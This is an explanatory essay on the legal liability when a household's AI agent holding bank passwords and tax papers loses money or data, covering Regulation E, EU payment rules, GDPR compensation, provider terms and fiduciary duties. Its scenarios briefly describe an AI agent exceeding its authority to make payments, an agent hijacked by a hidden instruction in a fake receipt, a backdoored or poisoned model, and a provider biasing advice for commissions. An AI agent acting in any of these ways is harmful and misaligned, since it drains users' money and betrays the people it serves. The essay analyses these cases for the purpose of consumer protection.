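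However, the rule excludes transfers by a person whom the customer "furnished" with the means of access, such as a card or password. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. A household that withdraws an agent's permission should therefore tell the bank as well as change the setting in the agent's app.

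### One lost payment, three causes

Suppose the household has given its agent the bank password, and $10,000 leaves the account.

In the simplest case, **the agent misunderstands**. The adults ask it to find out what deposit the roofer wants, and it pays the roofer $10,000. The household will probably bear this loss. A court might treat the AI provider as someone who received the password and merely exceeded its authority, or it might treat the agent as the household's own software, in which case the household itself made the payment. Regulation E offers no refund either way, although the household may be able to recover the money from the roofer.

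The result is much less certain if a stranger hijacks the agent with a hidden instruction in a fake charity receipt. The bank can argue that the household accepted the risk by giving the agent its password. The household can reply that the stranger started the transfer, that it never gave the stranger anything, and that the agent was just a tool. On that view, the stranger is like a hacker who takes over a family's laptop while it is logged in to the bank.

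The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither, so a court would have to decide whether the password went to the provider, which is an organisation, or only to a piece of software. The second reading seems more natural when the agent runs on the family's own computer, because then no company holds the password.

The household has another argument if someone planted a backdoor in the model. Under the official commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud. An attacker who publishes a tampered model as a helpful assistant and receives passwords from the people who install it has arguably obtained those passwords through fraud. The argument is weaker if an honest provider runs the model and an outsider poisoned its training data, because the household then gave its password to the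 honest provider.

The family may not know which of the three things happened, but in a lawsuit over an unauthorised transfer, the Act requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised it. This helps the family, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what its user authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The bank will argue that the family handed over its password, and a court may find that sufficient.

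*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect lawsuits. A family that approves a transfer to an account paying 3.4% instead of one paying 4.2% has no claim under these protections, because it authorised the transfer and still owns the money.

### Who has a right to connect to the account

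The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives US consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that required banks to share account data, free of charge, with services a customer chose. The services could collect only what they needed for the customer's request, could not use the data for targeted advertising, and had to renew the customer's permission every year.

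Banks immediately sued over the CFPB's 2024 rule. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB decided to rewrite it, and that October a federal court in Kentucky blocked the agency from enforcing the 2024 version during the rewrite. That version would not have ended the present dispute, because it covered account data and the details needed to set up a payment but did not require banks to let an agent log in and operate an account.

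The EU has more complete rules. Its second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, lets licensed companies read accounts and start payments with the customer's consent. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund the customer by the end of the next business day, even if it is not yet clear which company was at fault. If a licensed company started the payment and was at fault, it has to compensate the bank, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee for this purpose.

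A European customer may still have to pay up to €50 after losing a card or password, and all of the loss after acting with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent is grossly negligent, but it would have to prove this, and courts have not settled the question for AI agents. Most online payments also require a second check that shows the customer the amount and recipient, such as a fingerprint prompt on their phone. This would stop many hijacked payments, as long as the agent can't complete the check.

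EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 to replace the 2015 payments directive. The replacement requires banks to refund customers when fraudsters trick them by posing as the bank. The new rules include a transition period, so the 2015 directive still applies.

### Compensation for misused data

The amount of a lost payment is at least known, but if a host loses the household's wage forms, the family may suffer no financial loss for years, or ever.

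**In the EU**, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial harm caused by a breach of the regulation. In 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that claimants must have suffered actual harm, but that it need not be serious. Later that year, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, it ruled that a justified fear of misuse can count as harm. The organisation that controls the data must also prove that its security was adequate.

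Compensation under the GDPR is usually small. In a 2024 case about a leak of Facebook users' data, Germany's highest civil court indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for users losing control of their data, even without further harm. A family of four might get €400 on that basis, which would hardly pay for a lawyer, so the GDPR is more useful when many people sue together.

**The United States** has no general federal privacy law that lets individuals sue for damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had been sent to outside businesses claim damages for the error. The others had faced only a risk of harm, which was not enough. A household whose tax return has been stolen may face the same objection in federal court until someone uses it.

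Under California law, if a company's poor security lets a thief take certain unencrypted data, including names with Social Security numbers, each victim can claim between $107 and $799 without proving a financial loss. The law applies only to businesses above a certain size, so it might not cover a small firm behind a tax app.

Providers' terms reduce what users can recover. OpenAI's US consumer terms from December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. A household paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a stolen $10,000. The terms also sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, although new users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets less, because the licence excludes nearly all liability and the user has paid nothing.

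California law generally doesn't let a company use such clauses to exclude liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, and EU law restricts unfair consumer terms. A provider's cap protects it best when it was merely careless, and the provider could not safely rely on the cap if it had secretly sold the household's tax return.

### Why users struggle to prove their case

Suppose someone files a false tax return in one parent's name, using her Social Security number. The number passed through five companies: a tax app, a router, two hosts and a mail service. If exactly one of them leaked it and each is equally likely, there is a 20% chance that any given company did. A US civil court normally requires a probability above 50% to hold a defendant responsible, so the family could sue all five and lose every case, even though one of them leaked the number.

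The family usually can't be certain that one of the five leaked the Social Security number. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the numbers of about 147 million Americans, so the thief may have got it there. The family's case is stronger if the false return contains something that appeared only in the family's tax folder, such as the exact childcare bill. It would also help if a host admitted that thieves were copying prompts on the relevant day.

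US courts have sometimes eased this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Because the victim could not tell who had fired it, California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his. Both hunters had been careless, though, whereas four companies in a chain of five may have done nothing wrong. The GDPR goes further by making each company involved in the same processing liable for the whole damage, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

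Zero data retention, which otherwise protects users, can make it harder to prove what a hijacked agent read and why it made a payment, because the host deletes the evidence. A household that keeps its own record of the agent's actions still has some evidence to show a court.

Disloyal advice is even harder to prove. To show that the provider biased the model, the household that lost $48,000 on the more expensive fund would need thousands of other users' conversations, which the provider holds. A group of users could ask a court to make the provider release the conversations, but a ban on class actions makes it much harder for them to share the cost.

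The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a fault in an AI system caused the harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive has similar presumptions for technically complex products, and covers software sold after December 9, 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal files, such as family photographs deleted by an agent. It does not cover breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, such as savings that an agent gave away.

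### Should an AI provider owe its users loyalty?

Lawyers and financial advisers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put a client's interests before their own. A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, for example, and a financial adviser may not hide a commission. In Sahadi's *Seeking free money advice from AI?*, the security specialist Rachel Tobac says, "People are trusting AI tools like they're a trusted fiduciary," and adds that providers often write their policies to serve their own interests.

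In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed closing this gap by having online companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. He argued that these companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they know a great deal about their users, who know very little about them and can't check what they do. An AI agent with a family's tax papers and bank records fits this description better than the search engines and social networks he mainly had in mind.

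The duty of loyalty would also make the household's claim easier to prove. Under ordinary fiduciary law, a client can often claim a secret commission from an adviser without proving a loss. If the provider earned $200 for steering the household to the account that pays 3.4%, the household could claim the $200 without showing that it would otherwise have chosen the better account. This would take away the provider's profit from biased advice, but only if the household discovered the commission.

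Some automated services already operate under a fiduciary duty. US companies that use software to manage customers' investments generally register as investment advisers, and the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes them fiduciaries. The company owes the duty, so it applies whether or not software can be loyal. The Act might also cover a chatbot that recommends particular funds for pay, although OpenAI denies being an adviser and courts have yet to decide. The Act would not cover advice about an ordinary savings account.

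Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company funded by advertising can't serve its users loyally, because it earns more when users reveal more and buy more, and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. A vague duty might make such a company look trustworthy without changing its business. They preferred to change the business, for instance through competition law or limits on advertising.

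This objection is weaker on shareholders than on advertising, since law firms and investment companies also have owners and still have to obey the rules that protect clients. A court could enforce a ban on hidden commissions fairly easily, but it would struggle to decide whether showing an ad for a savings account under the household's question is disloyal. A provider funded by subscriptions would find the duty much easier to meet.

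A duty of loyalty also would not cover theft or hijacking. The duty of care would cover them if the provider had been careless, but the family would again have to prove the carelessness. A duty of confidentiality would not block a valid court order. With a free model that a household downloads and runs itself, no company handles the family's affairs, so it's unclear who would owe these duties.

Stricter duties could also raise prices or lead providers to refuse financial questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a human adviser. A narrow rule that bans undisclosed payments for recommendations and makes the provider surrender them would avoid most of this harm. It would protect the household from the biased fund recommendation, but not from theft.

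Legislators have adopted the idea only in part. Congress has not passed the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018 and later reintroduced. The bill would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies, and would forbid them to use personal data for their own benefit in ways that foreseeably cause users material financial harm. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires certain companies that broker personal data to act in people's best interest when helping them exercise their rights, but most AI providers are not such brokers.

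In August 2025, the CFPB asked whether only representatives with fiduciary duties should be able to request a customer's bank data. If it adopted that restriction, an AI provider might have to accept a duty of loyalty to connect to an account. On October 27, 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo urged Congress to require agents with bank access to meet safety standards and to decide who pays when those agents exceed their authority. LampLighter (2026) reproduces his post in *Bank of America*.
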